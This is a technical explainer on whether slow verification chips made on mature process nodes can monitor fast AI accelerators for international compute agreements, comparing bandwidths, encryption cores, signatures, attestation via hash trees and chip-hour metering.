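# What slow, widely manufacturable verification chips can monitor on fast AI accelerators

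## The module, the accelerator and the gap in speed

An AI accelerator is a chip that does the arithmetic for training and running AI models. The graphics processors (GPUs) that NVIDIA and AMD sell to data centers are the best-known kind. Developers train the largest models on many thousands of accelerators at once, so the chips are a natural place to check whether a state is keeping to an international agreement on AI. A verification module is a small trusted device that records, signs or limits what an accelerator does, so that other states can check compliance. The idea is still mostly a proposal. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) caution in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* that engineers have yet to build or stress-test many of the technologies such modules would need.

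Suppose two rival states agree to limit the number of arithmetic operations used to train any one model. Each wants evidence that the other complies, but neither wants to open its code, data and models to the other's inspectors. An inspector whom both sides trusted could examine everything and report only the verdict, but Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025), in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, think it extremely difficult to find anyone whom all the major powers would trust that far. They propose using hardware instead. In their design, called flexHEG, an auditable chip, the guarantee processor, shares a tamper-proof enclosure with the accelerator. It could sign a statement that a training run stayed under the limit without revealing the exact count, and the parties could also configure it to block a run that broke the rule. Such a module cannot help find undeclared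 data centers, a task that Baker and colleagues separate from checking declared computing.

A signed statement is only as trustworthy as the chip that signed it, which is the argument for making the module with an old manufacturing process, or mature node. The state under inspection may help design or make the module, and Petrie and Aarne (2025), in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, point out that it could plant subtle weaknesses. Advanced factories offer little choice of supplier, since one Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes most of the accelerators in use. Many more countries have factories for older processes, so each party could fabricate its own copies of an agreed design. Inspectors could also take chips at random and compare scans of them with the published design, which is easier when the features are large. Petrie and Aarne also suggest buying guarantee processors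 from several manufacturers, running the same instructions on all of them and comparing the outputs. The drawback of using an older process is that the chips are slower.

### Nodes, rates and units

Chipmakers name each generation of manufacturing process, or node, by a length, such as 180 nm, 28 nm or 3 nm. The length once roughly matched a real dimension of the transistor, but it no longer does. A smaller number still generally means more transistors in the same area and less energy per operation. The mature nodes considered here range from 180 nm, which entered production around 1999, to 28 nm, which entered production around 2011. AMD lists its newest accelerator, the MI455X, as a mixture of 2 nm and 3 nm silicon with 320 billion transistors.

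"Fast" can mean several things for a chip. Bandwidth is the amount of data that crosses a link each second, latency is the delay before a given piece of data arrives, and processing rate is the amount of work a chip does each second on the data it has. A module can be fast enough by one measure and too slow by another, as encryption shows. Petrie and Aarne estimate that a chip needs about 75 operations to encrypt and authenticate one byte. Their example is the H100, an NVIDIA accelerator from 2022 whose links to neighboring chips carry 900 GB/s. Encrypting and authenticating all that traffic would take 67.5 trillion operations a second, which is about 3% of the H100's capacity for 8-bit arithmetic but a larger share of a slower module's. A module with links fast enough to receive the traffic would still fall behind if it could not do the arithmetic at that rate. If the traffic had to pass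 through the module, any delay it added would also hold up the accelerators on both sides.

Bandwidth figures are easy to misread because they differ in units and in whether they count one direction or both. Network engineers count in bits and memory makers in bytes. A byte is eight bits, so a network link of 800 Gb/s (gigabits per second) carries 100 GB/s (gigabytes per second). Most links carry data both ways at once, and manufacturers often add the two flows together. For the link between the MI455X and its host processor, the hardware news site ServeTheHome gives 128 GB/s, which counts one direction, and AMD gives 256 GB/s, which counts both.

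### Outward from the arithmetic

The widest flow of data in an accelerator runs between the processor and its high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which consists of stacks of memory chips in the same package. HBM holds the model's weights, intermediate results (activations) and, during training, the corrections to the weights (gradients). This flow is the hardest for an outsider to reach because its wires never leave the package.

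Accelerators also have links to one another, called NVLink by NVIDIA and UALoE by AMD. In the newest systems, these links join 72 accelerators in a rack closely enough to work as one machine. A separate link connects the accelerator to the host processor, the ordinary CPU that sends it programs and much of its data. This link is often PCIe, the general-purpose connection for cards inside a server, though manufacturers increasingly use faster links of their own. Traffic for other racks leaves through a network interface controller (NIC). All of these routes are part of the data path.

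The management bus is a low-speed connection in the control path. A supervising controller uses it to read temperatures and voltages or change settings. A common standard for such buses is I²C, which uses two wires and runs at 400 kb/s (50 kB/s) in its "fast mode".

| Route | NVIDIA Rubin (2026) | AMD MI455X (2026) | H100 figures in the 2025 proposals |
|---|---|---|---|
| HBM | 19.2 TB/s | 23.3 TB/s | about 3 TB/s |
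| Links between accelerators | 3 TB/s | 3.6 TB/s | 900 GB/s |
| Link to the host processor | PCIe, 128 GB/s; NVLink-C2C, 1.8 TB/s for a pair of GPUs | Infinity Fabric, 256 GB/s | PCIe, 128 GB/s |
| NIC | 450 GB/s | 600 GB/s | 100 GB/s one way (a 2025 NIC, not specific to the H100) |
| Management bus, if I²C fast mode | 50 kB/s | 50 kB/s | 50 kB/s |

The Rubin figures come from NVIDIA's specifications for the Vera Rubin NVL72, a rack of 72 Rubin GPUs, except for the PCIe entry. For that entry, ServeTheHome's coverage of the Hot Chips 2026 conference describes a fifth-generation PCIe connection with 16 lanes, and AMD's datasheet for an earlier accelerator lists that type of connection at 128 GB/s. The MI455X figures come from AMD's white paper on the chip's architecture, and the H100 figures come from Petrie and Aarne. Link figures add both directions unless marked otherwise. The bottom row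 uses the rate of the I²C standard because NVIDIA's and AMD's headline specifications don't include the management bus.

NVIDIA is shipping Rubin in volume. Shilov (2026), in *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion*, reported the platform's first quarter of sales in November. By the start of December, NVIDIA was shipping more than 1,000 racks a month, according to 박 (2026), in *엔비디아 베라 루빈 '폭풍 출하'…한국산 HBM4도 '불티'*. That is about 72,000 GPUs a month, so a treaty requiring one module per accelerator would need as many modules each month for this product alone. AMD gives 23 July 2026 as the launch date of the MI455X.

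Many pages still list higher HBM and NVLink bandwidths for Rubin than NVIDIA now specifies. *Nvidia forced to dial back key bandwidth targets on Vera Rubin hardware* (Amir, 2026) reported at the end of October that NVIDIA had quietly edited the specification sheet. According to PCW Plus' *Az Nvidia csökkentette a Vera Rubin hivatalos sávszélességi adatait*, HBM fell from 22 to 19.2 TB/s and NVLink from 3.6 to 3 TB/s, while the network figure for the whole rack rose from 28.8 to 32.4 TB/s. These are all peak ratings. Real workloads move less data, by an amount that depends on the program, but a module that had to catch everything would have to handle the peak.

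A Rubin GPU has about 43 times as much bandwidth to its own memory as to the network, so a module at the NIC has to handle far less data per second than one at the memory, but it also misses more. The rack holds 20.7 TB of HBM, enough for a very large model, and once the weights are loaded, the GPUs can exchange intermediate results over NVLink indefinitely without sending any through a NIC.

### Sixty million to one

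The largest gap is between the memory and the management bus. The H100's memory is rated at 3 TB/s, or 24 trillion bits a second, which is 60 million times the bus's 400,000 bits a second. One second of peak memory traffic would take 60 million seconds, or about 23 months, to cross the bus. For a Rubin GPU the ratio is 384 million, and a second of peak traffic would take 12 years. These figures are calculated from rated speeds and ignore the bus's own overhead, which would make the transfers take slightly longer.

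Whether a slow module can handle a given check depends on how much data the check needs. The ratio is weak evidence against slow modules, since nobody proposes to send the contents of HBM over a management bus. A temperature reading takes a couple of bytes. A digest, the short fingerprint that a cryptographic hash function makes from any amount of data, typically takes 32 bytes and would cross the bus in under a millisecond.

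A log of the programs that an accelerator runs would fit less easily on the bus. Petrie and Aarne roughly estimate that an accelerator processes 10 kernels a second (a kernel is a single program, such as a matrix multiplication) and that 1 KB is enough to describe each one. The log would then grow by 10 KB/s, or 80 kb/s, a fifth of what the bus can carry. Ten a second looks low, though, because many kernels finish in well under a millisecond. At 1,000 a second, the log would need 20 times the capacity of the bus. Even this higher rate is only 1 MB/s, compared with 19.2 million MB/s for Rubin's memory in the table. A somewhat faster control link would be enough to carry the log.

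A slow module can easily receive and sign the digest, but it is too slow to compute the digest itself. To fingerprint the full 288 GB of memory on a Rubin GPU, some circuit has to read all of it. The accelerator's own circuits could do this in about 15 milliseconds at the rated speed and pass the 32-byte result to the module. The module would need 67 days to read the same memory over the 400 kb/s bus, and the contents would change many times before it finished. The other state therefore has to trust that the accelerator, which is the device under suspicion, computed the digest correctly. Petrie and Aarne raise a similar worry about a module in the place of a server's management controller. Such a module is easy to install, but it sits off the main data path, so an attacker may find its readings easier to fake.

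More bandwidth can therefore partly replace trust in the accelerator. A module that receives the raw data can rely less on the accelerator, but if it receives only summaries, there must be some other reason to trust them.

### Four ways to place the trust

The proposals differ mainly in what that other reason is.

- A module beside the data path carries none of the accelerator's traffic and works from low-rate evidence such as power readings, signed identities and counts of use; Petrie and Aarne describe several versions, and Baker and colleagues propose power meters and other analog sensors.
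- Trusted logic on the data path, which Petrie and Aarne call an Interlock and favor for the more robust guarantees, handles everything that enters or leaves the accelerator and can inspect, encrypt or stop it.
- Checks on a random sample keep a small, unpredictable part of the traffic or the work and re-run it later on a trusted cluster, a small set of computers that both parties have secured; Baker and colleagues develop this approach, and Yonadav Shavit set out an earlier scheme for training runs, with random snapshots of memory, in 2023.
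- In the last design the accelerator computes a cryptographic proof that it ran the program its owner claims, and a much slower chip checks the proof; its main proponents are cryptographers who work on zero-knowledge proofs for machine learning.

These designs can be combined in one device. Petrie and Aarne's preferred system puts an Interlock in the NIC and also has the guarantee processor recompute a random portion of the accelerator's results.

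These proposals do not require a 28 nm chip, let alone a 180 nm one. Petrie and Aarne specify the guarantee processor by its functions and performance, not by its process node. In the summary of their report, Baker and colleagues call for "mutually vetted devices", also without naming a node. The pairing with a mature node is an inference from the aim of having a chip that rivals can make and inspect for themselves. Some of the performance Petrie and Aarne want favors a newer node. They would like the guarantee processor to match one of the 192 processing blocks on NVIDIA's Blackwell, the generation before Rubin, although they allow that less could work. For the version in the NIC, they also want encryption at 800 Gb/s, and ideally 1,600 Gb/s, or else trustworthy control over separate hardware that can do it. Both rates are demanding for a 28 nm chip, and 1,600 Gb/s is 4 million times the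 rate of the management bus.

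## What circuits at 28 nm to 180 nm can do

An 800 Gb/s link delivers 1,600 bits in every cycle of a 500 MHz clock, a moderate speed for a 28 nm chip. A chip's throughput is the number of bits it processes per cycle multiplied by its clock rate, so a designer can raise throughput without a faster clock by running more circuits in parallel. The bigger constraints of an old process are how many circuits fit on the chip, how much power they draw and how fast data can get in and out.

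### Speeds from published chips

Open-source chips at 130 nm are the existing chips most like a module that several states could inspect, because their designers publish everything down to the layout. *Basilisk* (Sauter, Benz and colleagues, 2025) reports measurements of one of the largest, a 34 mm² processor that can run Linux, which reached 62 MHz at its normal voltage and 102 MHz at a higher one. *HyperCroc* (2026) reports 72 MHz for Croc, a much smaller microcontroller, though Sauter and colleagues list the same test chip at 80 MHz. *FPGA with Improved Routability and Robustness in 130nm CMOS* (2017) reports 30 to 100 MHz for a chip whose logic users can rearrange after manufacture, and the circuits that fill the most of the chip run slowest. Design software predicts 70 to 81 MHz for the simple processors in *Wildcat* (2025).

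Higher speeds are physically possible. In the early 2000s Intel sold 130 nm Pentium 4 processors that ran at more than 3 GHz, but they needed hand-tuned circuits and drew tens of watts. A module that rival states have to understand and check would probably look more like Basilisk, so 100 MHz is a fair assumption for 130 nm and 180 nm.

Simple designs run several times faster at the newer end of the range. *Okapi* (2023) cites 594 MHz for BOOMv2, an open-source processor at 28 nm, and Google ran its first TPU, a 28 nm AI accelerator, at 700 MHz. For 65 nm, *A Unified Cryptoprocessor for Lattice-based Signature and Key-exchange* (2022) gives 400 MHz, predicted by design software rather than measured.

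| | 28 nm | 65 nm | 130 nm | 180 nm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clock rate | 700 MHz (chip in service) | 400 MHz (simulated) | 62–102 MHz (measured) | 85 MHz (simulated) |
| SerDes, per lane | 25 Gb/s (commercial chip) | 10 Gb/s (estimated) | 3 Gb/s (estimated) | 2.5 Gb/s (estimated) |
| AES-GCM encryption, one core | 90 Gb/s (estimated) | 51 Gb/s (calculated) | 8–13 Gb/s (calculated) | 11 Gb/s (calculated) |
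| Hashing, one core | 32 Gb/s (calculated) | 18 Gb/s (calculated) | 3–5 Gb/s (calculated) | 4.4 Gb/s (simulated) |
| Elliptic-curve signature, dedicated circuit | 0.3 ms (estimated) | 0.5 ms (estimated) | 2–3 ms (estimated) | 2 ms (estimated) |
| ML-DSA-65 signature, software | 46 ms (calculated) | 80 ms (calculated) | 310–520 ms (calculated) | 380 ms (calculated) |
| Converter sampling rate | at least 1 GS/s (estimated) | at least 1 GS/s (estimated) | at least 100 MS/s (estimated) | at least 100 MS/s (estimated) |
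| On-chip memory in 10 mm² | 2 MiB (calculated) | 500 KiB (estimated) | 150 KiB (calculated) | 80 KiB (estimated) |

A SerDes sends and receives bits one after another over a single lane of a link. A converter turns a voltage into numbers, and its rate is measured in samples per second (1 GS/s is a billion samples per second). The estimates for SerDes, converters and elliptic-curve signatures are rough engineering estimates, and real chips can differ from them by a factor of two or more. The signature estimate assumes 200,000 clock cycles per signature.

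Most of the calculated entries are the clock rate in the top row multiplied by the work a circuit does per cycle. For hashing, the circuit is a SHA3-256 core that absorbs 1,088 bits every 24 cycles. The 180 nm hashing entry is instead for Grøstl, a losing candidate in the SHA-3 competition, and comes from the ECRYPT Hash Function Website's *SHA-3 Hardware Implementations*. The memory figures are based on the area of the largest memories on the TPU and Basilisk, scaled for the other two nodes. Even at 28 nm, a small module can hold only a few megabytes, so it has to process most data as it arrives.

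### Signatures

Signing a 32-byte digest involves little data but many steps. ML-DSA, a newer US standard that should also withstand quantum computers, is slower on a small chip than the elliptic-curve signatures common today. *Benchmarking NIST-Standardised ML-KEM and ML-DSA on ARM Cortex-M0+* (2026) measured ML-DSA on one of Arm's simplest processors, running at 125 MHz. A signature at the middle of the three standard security settings, ML-DSA-65, took 257 ms on average, or 32 million cycles. The 99th-percentile signature took 953 ms, because the algorithm discards unsuitable results and tries again. The table applies the average cycle count to other clock rates.

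Dedicated circuits can greatly reduce such times without a faster clock. Tomasi, Schöffel and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient TCitH-Based Alternatives to SLH-DSA*, designed a 22 nm chip, slightly newer than the mature range, for another quantum-resistant signature scheme called Mirath. The scheme's reference software took 29 seconds per signature on the chip's 500 MHz processor. After the team added circuits for the slow steps, a signature took 2.99 ms in simulation at the same clock rate, almost 10,000 times faster. Tomasi and colleagues report similar times for published ML-DSA chips. The 65 nm cryptoprocessor described above runs Dilithium, the scheme that became ML-DSA, and its logic occupies only 0.317 mm², excluding memory. A 65 nm module could therefore very likely sign in milliseconds. One made on an older process would need more area and perhaps tens of milliseconds.

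ML-DSA also produces longer signatures. *Zirah* (2026), which describes a small signing device, gives 3,309 bytes for ML-DSA-65, compared with 64 bytes for a common elliptic-curve signature. Sending the ML-DSA-65 signature over a 50 kB/s management bus would take 66 ms, so a module with a dedicated signing circuit could spend more time sending each signature than computing it.

### One block per cycle

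Encryption best shows how parallel circuits make up for a slow clock. AES, the standard cipher for bulk data, scrambles each 128-bit block in a series of rounds, ten for a 128-bit key. A compact core contains the circuit for one round and reuses it. One such core, in *An Energy-Efficient Reconfigurable DTLS Cryptographic Engine for Securing Internet-of-Things Applications* (2019), takes 11 cycles per block, which would give 5.8 Gb/s at 500 MHz.

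A pipelined core has a separate circuit for every round, arranged like an assembly line. Each block still takes about 11 cycles to get through, but a new one enters in every cycle, so the core finishes one block per cycle:

128 bits × 500 million cycles per second = 64 Gb/s

At 64 Gb/s per core, an 800 Gb/s link needs 13 cores. Memory traffic of 3 TB/s, about what an H100 can move, is 24,000 Gb/s and needs 375 cores. At 100 MHz, a core handles 12.8 Gb/s, so the link needs 63 cores and the memory traffic needs 1,875.

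Other designs support the assumption of one block per cycle. *Design Conductor 2.0* (2026) describes a core, designed by an AI agent, that exceeds 400 Gb/s at 3.2 GHz in a simulated 7 nm process. At that clock rate, 128 bits per cycle is 410 Gb/s. For 28 nm, *Tessera* (2026) projects 179.2 Gb/s from two cores at 700 MHz, which is exactly 128 bits per core per cycle. Nine cores at 700 MHz would be enough for the 800 Gb/s link.

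The cores can share the work because AES-GCM encrypts a running counter and combines the result with the data, so no block has to wait for the one before it. GCM also computes a tag that reveals tampering, which takes one multiplication per block. Each multiplication uses the previous result, but designers can split the chain into several and combine their results at the end. Each core needs its own multiplier to keep up, which adds some area to the figures below.

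Hashing is harder to divide among cores, because a hash function normally needs the result for one block before it can start the next. The module can cut the data into pieces, hash them on separate cores and then hash the resulting digests together, or the designer can fit more work into each cycle. The ECRYPT Hash Function Website's *SHA-3 Hardware Implementations Round Three* lists two versions of Blue Midnight Wish, a candidate function. A 180 nm version lays out the whole computation for a 512-bit block as one large circuit and handles 5.36 Gb/s at only 10.46 MHz. A 90 nm version reuses part of its circuitry and needs 298 MHz to reach 8.49 Gb/s. The 180 nm design reaches 63% of the 90 nm design's throughput with a clock 28 times slower and slightly more gates (170,000 against 150,000).

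At 28 nm the cores are small and use little power. *Tessera* estimates that a pipelined core needs about 100,000 gates, 0.04 mm², and 0.5 picojoules for each bit it encrypts. Thirteen cores would take about half a square millimeter and 0.4 W. These figures are projections from other designs, not measurements, but a survey in *An IoT Endpoint System-on-Chip for Secure and Energy-Efficient Near-Sensor Analytics* (2016) includes a 65 nm design that encrypts up to 620 Gb/s per watt, or 1.6 picojoules per bit, which is plausible for a node two generations older. The same survey mentions a commercial security chip that runs at only 20 Mb/s, 40,000 times less than the link needs. Small devices seldom need more, so the speed of existing security chips is weak evidence of what their process allows.

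Petrie and Aarne calculate that encrypting an H100's links takes 67.5 trillion operations a second, but 113 dedicated cores running at 500 MHz could do it in about 4.5 mm².

At 180 nm the same core would take up roughly 1 to 2 mm², and processing each bit would use perhaps 25 times as much energy. Sixty-three cores would still fit on a large chip. The 1,875 cores for memory traffic would need at least 1,900 mm², more than twice the largest area a lithography machine can normally print as one chip.

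### Getting data in and out

None of these figures covers moving the data onto the chip, and published throughputs can exclude the time this takes. *Silicon Implementation of SHA-3 Finalists* compares earlier studies of hash circuits and notes that those at 180 nm and 90 nm assumed an interface of infinite bandwidth, so their cores never waited for input.

The Basilisk chip's cache can move 473 MB/s and its external memory controller 124 MB/s, but its link to other chips carries only 62 Mb/s, or one bit per clock cycle. An AES core on Basilisk would take in 128 bits per cycle, so it would need 128 such links to stay busy. HyperCroc, the successor to Croc, has a target of 800 MB/s to external memory at 100 MHz, which would be only half of what one AES core could take in.

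Basilisk's link is slow because it uses ordinary digital circuits. A SerDes is much faster, but it is a delicate analog circuit that must recover a clean signal from a distorted one billions of times a second. At 25 Gb/s per lane, a module needs 32 lanes to receive one direction of an 800 Gb/s link. If the module sits in the middle of the link, it needs 32 lanes facing the accelerator and 32 facing the network, each with a receiver and a transmitter. Handling both directions also takes 25 AES cores instead of 13.

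Each lane uses four pins, two for receiving and two for sending, according to the pin list that the Open Compute Project publishes for one of Facebook's switches. So 64 lanes need 256 signal pins, plus many more pins for power and ground. With 180 nm lanes at 2.5 Gb/s, the same module would need 640 lanes and 2,560 signal pins.

| | 28 nm, 500 MHz, 25 Gb/s lanes | 180 nm, 100 MHz, 2.5 Gb/s lanes |
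|---|---|---|
| AES cores for 800 Gb/s, one direction | 13 | 63 |
| Area of those cores | 0.5 mm² | 60–130 mm² |
| Power of those cores | 0.4 W | about 10 W |
| Lanes to receive 800 Gb/s | 32 | 320 |
| AES cores for 3 TB/s | 375 | 1,875 |
| Area of those cores | 15 mm² | 1,900–3,800 mm² |
| Power of those cores | 12 W | about 300 W |
| Lanes to receive 3 TB/s | 960 | 9,600 |

All the entries are calculated, and the 180 nm areas and powers are the least certain because they are scaled up from the 28 nm estimates. At 28 nm, the number of lanes limits a design long before the area of the cores does. The 375 cores for memory traffic would fit in 15 mm², but the traffic would also need 960 lanes, and no ordinary chip has that many. The lanes also use more power than the cores. A 25 Gb/s SerDes at 28 nm typically draws a few tenths of a watt, so the 64 lanes of an in-line module might draw around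 20 W, while its AES cores would draw less than 1 W.

Lane speeds also have to match at both ends. An 800 Gb/s port usually has eight lanes at 100 Gb/s or four at 200 Gb/s, and a 25 Gb/s receiver cannot read either. Another chip would have to split each fast lane into slower ones, which would probably require a newer process. This reliance on a newer chip matters less on the network side, where the data would already be encrypted. On the accelerator's side, the splitter would handle unencrypted data, so the states would again have to trust a chip that few of them can make.

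Adding parallel circuits does not shorten delays either. A block that needs 11 cycles takes 22 nanoseconds in a core at 500 MHz and 110 nanoseconds at 100 MHz, regardless of how many cores run in parallel.

### Two large 28 nm chips

Some 28 nm chips have handled very high data rates for years. Broadcom announced its Tomahawk Ethernet switch chip in 2014 with a capacity of 3.2 Tb/s and a delay of under 400 nanoseconds. TSMC made it at 28 nm, with 7 billion transistors and 128 SerDes lanes at 25 Gb/s each, according to The Next Platform, a news site about data-center hardware. AIwire's *Broadcom Fights Off Ethernet Rivals With Tomahawk Chips* (2014) reports that the capacity is full duplex, so the chip can carry 3.2 Tb/s in each direction at once.

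An in-line module for one 800 Gb/s link would have to receive 1.6 Tb/s, counting both directions, which is half of Tomahawk's capacity. Tomahawk doesn't encrypt the data it forwards, but 50 AES cores at 500 MHz could encrypt everything it receives and would add only about 2 mm². A chip with Tomahawk's capacity could not keep up with an accelerator's memory traffic. A single stack of HBM4, the newest generation of HBM, carries 20.48 Tb/s according to *Scaling Routers with In-Package Optics and High-Bandwidth Memories* (2026), more than six times what Tomahawk can receive, and an accelerator has several stacks.

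Tomahawk's power and size are less certain, because Broadcom doesn't publish the wattage or die area of its switch chips. *Burn-In at an Inflection Point* (Israni, 2026) lists an unnamed 28 nm switch chip at 200 W, in a package 57.5 mm on a side, and a 28 nm network processor at 130 W among its stress-tested chips. Tomahawk is probably in the same range. Newer processes save much of this power. The Next Platform reported that Tomahawk 3, at 16 nm, draws a little more than half as much per 100 Gb/s port.

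Google's first TPU was a 28 nm chip that ran at 700 MHz. *In-Datacenter Performance Analysis of a Tensor Processing Unit* (Jouppi, Young and colleagues, 2017) gives its peak as 92 trillion 8-bit operations a second. The chip has 65,536 small circuits that each do a multiplication and an addition every cycle, and 65,536 × 2 × 700 million is 91.8 trillion. Its peak was 35 times that of Intel's Haswell server processor, which did 2.6 trillion such operations a second. Haswell was built on a newer 22 nm process and ran at 2.3 GHz, more than three times the TPU's clock rate.

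The TPU was also fairly small and cool. Jouppi and colleagues measured 40 W when the chip was busy, against a design limit of 75 W, and reported that its die was no more than half the size of Haswell's, or at most 331 mm². Its peak throughput is about a twentieth of an H100's 8-bit peak, which is substantial for a chip that would check a fraction of another chip's work. This comparison slightly overstates the TPU's capability, because it handles only integers, while developers train models mostly with floating-point numbers.

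Memory bandwidth usually limited the TPU before arithmetic did. Its external memory supplied only 34 GB/s, so the chip had to do about 1,350 multiply-and-add steps with each byte of weights to reach its peak speed. Four of the six applications that Jouppi and colleagues tested did fewer steps per byte, so memory limited their speed. A 28 nm module that recomputed an accelerator's work would face the same problem, and would also have to get its inputs from the accelerator.

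### Inspection, and why the nodes need separate verdicts

Tomahawk and the TPU show that chips made on mature nodes can be fast. Chips like these may still be unsuitable as verification modules, because large chips are much harder to inspect.

Basilisk contains 2.7 million gate equivalents, or about 11 million transistors at four per gate. Broadcom's Tomahawk has roughly 650 times as many transistors. Sauter and colleagues argue that a fully open design process lets anyone verify a chip step by step, from the source code to the layout. They have shown that such a process can produce a working chip of Basilisk's size, but inspectors would still have to confirm that the factory followed the layout. Tomahawk's design is proprietary, so outsiders would not have a layout to compare with the chip.

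Examining finished silicon is slow. TechInsights' *Broadcom BCM56960 Gigabit Ethernet StrataXGS Tomahawk I Digital Functional Analysis* is a commercial teardown in which analysts stripped the chip down to its transistor gates, photographed it with an electron microscope and mapped the main blocks. Such a map shows what each region of the chip is for, but it would not reveal a small change to a few gates among billions.

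Chips with smaller features are harder to image. At 180 nm the wires are near the limit of what an optical microscope can resolve, and at 28 nm they are far below it. If the images have to become finer in proportion to the node, a full picture of one layer of the TPU would need up to 1,400 times as many points as a picture of one layer of the 5 mm² Croc chip at 130 nm. Comparing the TPU's thousands of identical multipliers with one another would help inspectors somewhat. SerDes circuits also repeat to some extent, but their analog behavior depends on exact dimensions and materials that are difficult to judge from a picture. According to The Next Platform, the SerDes circuits in Tomahawk 3 and 4 also contain small Arm processors with their own firmware, which inspectors would have to check too.

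Adding parallel circuits uses area and power and makes a chip harder to inspect. Broadcom increased Tomahawk 4's capacity by adding processing pipelines instead of raising the clock rate. Adding pipelines usually means duplicating the memory tables each one uses. A verification module would have less to duplicate. An in-line encryptor for 800 Gb/s needs 64 lanes, 25 AES cores and a small controller, so it could be far simpler than Tomahawk 4, though its SerDes would still be difficult to inspect.

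Chips made on "mature" processes differ widely in what they can do. At the clock rates assumed here, a 28 nm AES core encrypts five times as much data per second as a 180 nm core, and roughly 125 to 250 times as much per square millimeter. Lanes at 28 nm are also about ten times faster. A 28 nm chip could plausibly encrypt an 800 Gb/s link if something else converted the lane speeds. A 180 nm module with eight lanes could take in about 20 Gb/s, a fortieth of that link, and two AES cores could keep up with that rate. The module would be fast enough for signatures, digests and sensor readings, but not for copying or encrypting the traffic on a modern link.

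However, a state is much more likely to be able to make a 180 nm module itself than a 28 nm one. Factories need immersion lithography machines to make 28 nm chips, and only ASML and Nikon build those, while 180 nm production uses older and much more widespread equipment. A 65 nm chip is a possible compromise. At 400 MHz, it would need 16 AES cores for one direction of the 800 Gb/s link, which is easily feasible. But at an estimated 10 Gb/s per lane, it would need 160 lanes to sit in the middle of the link, more than Tomahawk has.

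## The case for a module beside the accelerator: signing and metering

Many facts that treaty inspectors would want can be stated briefly, however much data lies behind them. Inspectors might ask how many operations a training run used, or whether the model a company serves to the public is the one that passed its safety tests. Baker and colleagues give the example of a rule requiring developers to test how much each frontier model helps people obtain weapons of mass destruction before deploying it widely. A signed answer takes a few kilobytes whether the model's weights fill 1 GB or 1 TB. A module that handles only the answers can stay off the data path and work over a very slow connection.

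This placement also adds no delay to the accelerator's traffic, and the accelerator keeps working if the module fails. Petrie and Aarne point out that a component on the data path may need upgrades as accelerators get faster, while a passive measuring device would need fewer changes. A slow connection also limits how much data a compromised module could steal. Copying 1 TB of weights over a 50 kB/s management bus would take 231 days. Small secrets, such as the settings for a training run, could still leak in seconds, so the state under inspection would want to check the module's outgoing messages.

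### One attestation, step by step

An attestation is a signed statement about a device's identity, software or activity. Suppose an inspector wants to confirm that a group of accelerators holds the model their owner declared.

1. The inspector's computer sends the module a challenge of 32 random bytes. The reply must include these bytes, so the owner can't reuse a recording of an earlier reply.
2. The accelerators read the weights from their own memory.
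3. They hash the weights to a 32-byte digest and send it to the module.
4. The module combines the challenge, the digest and the time, and signs the result with a private key that never leaves the chip.
5. The inspector's computer checks the signature with the module's public key, then compares the digest with that of the tested model.

Servers already have standard messages for such exchanges. The SPDM protocol defines the challenges and replies, and the MCTP management transport can carry them over I²C or PCIe, according to DMTF's *MCTP and PLDM Enhacements for OCP Use Cases*.

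The signature, 3,309 bytes with ML-DSA-65, is the longest message in the exchange. Sending it over the 400 kb/s bus takes about 0.08 seconds, including the acknowledgement bit that I²C adds to every byte and the header that MCTP adds to every packet. The challenge and the digest take about a millisecond each. The public key is 1,952 bytes, according to Open Quantum Safe's *ML-DSA*, but the inspector needs it only once. ML-DSA-87, the strongest setting, has 4,627-byte signatures that would take about 0.12 seconds to send.

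Designers should avoid fixing ML-DSA-65 permanently in the module's circuits. In November 2026, Anthropic published a quantum algorithm for the kind of mathematical problem that ML-DSA relies on. NIST (2026), the US standards agency, remains confident in its standards, but the Cryptography Incident Review Group expects the attack to improve and recommends schemes that operators can replace quickly (*Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography*, 2026). Ryan also advises preparing for a change of key size or algorithm (*Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results*, 2026).

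All of these delays are small compared with the time a module would need to hash the weights itself. At 10 Gb/s, which is between the speeds of a 180 nm and a 28 nm hash core, 1 TB would take 800 seconds:

8 trillion bits ÷ 10 billion bits per second = 800 seconds

Even that assumes a 10 Gb/s connection, 25,000 times faster than the bus. During training the weights also change every few seconds, so the accelerators would have to pause or set aside a copy while the module worked.

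The fast side therefore has to compute the digest, and the inspector has to trust that it hashed the right data. Four Rubin GPUs can hold 1 TB of weights and would probably take a few tenths of a second to hash them, mostly because of the hashing arithmetic rather than the memory reads.

### Checking pieces with a hash tree

Checking data against an ordinary digest means hashing all of it again. A hash tree, also called a Merkle tree, makes it possible to check a small piece. The accelerators divide the 1 TB into a million pieces of 1 MB and hash each piece. They then hash the digests in pairs, which leaves half a million, and repeat this until a single 32-byte digest, called the root, remains. This takes 20 rounds, because a million is just under 2²⁰.

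The module stores and signs only the root. To check the data later, it picks a piece at random and asks the host for that piece and its sibling digests, one from each level of the tree. It hashes the piece, hashes the result together with the first sibling, and continues up the tree. If the piece is unchanged, the module arrives at the root it stored. The siblings take up very little space:

20 levels × 32 bytes = 640 bytes

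A tree also suits the accelerators, because thousands of circuits on a GPU can hash separate pieces at the same time. Hashing the pairs adds only about 64 MB to the 1 TB of data.

On a slow bus, the 640 bytes of siblings take less than 20 ms to send, but a 1 MB piece takes more than 20 seconds, so smaller pieces work better. With 4 KB pieces, the tree has 28 levels and the siblings total 896 bytes, so a whole check needs about 5 KB and 0.13 seconds. If 1% of the pieces were missing or altered, 300 random checks would take about 40 seconds and have a 95% chance of finding at least one. If only one piece were altered, the same checks would almost certainly miss it.

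Passing these checks shows that the owner still has the data that went into the root, though the accelerator may have computed with something else. Petrie and Aarne describe an audit that would test what the accelerator computed. The hardware stores digests of memory snapshots taken at random times, and the developer later gives auditors the full snapshots, with the code and input data that explain how each one led to the next. If the stored digests were roots, auditors could also confirm parts of a snapshot without receiving all of it.

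### Hours, cycles and counters

Metering means keeping a tamper-resistant count of use. Baker and colleagues distinguish between checking that declared work was as claimed and checking that the declared work accounts for all the use of a known data center. Metering helps mainly with the second check.

The simplest unit is the chip-hour, one accelerator running for one hour. Multiplying chip-hours by an accelerator's peak speed gives the most operations it could have done. An H100 can do about 10¹⁵ 16-bit operations a second, so a training run of 10²⁶ operations needs at least 28 million chip-hours, or 10,000 H100s for 116 days. Training runs often reach less than half of peak speed, so this figure can be more than twice the true count. If the developer trains with 8-bit numbers, the calculation has to use the higher 8-bit speed.

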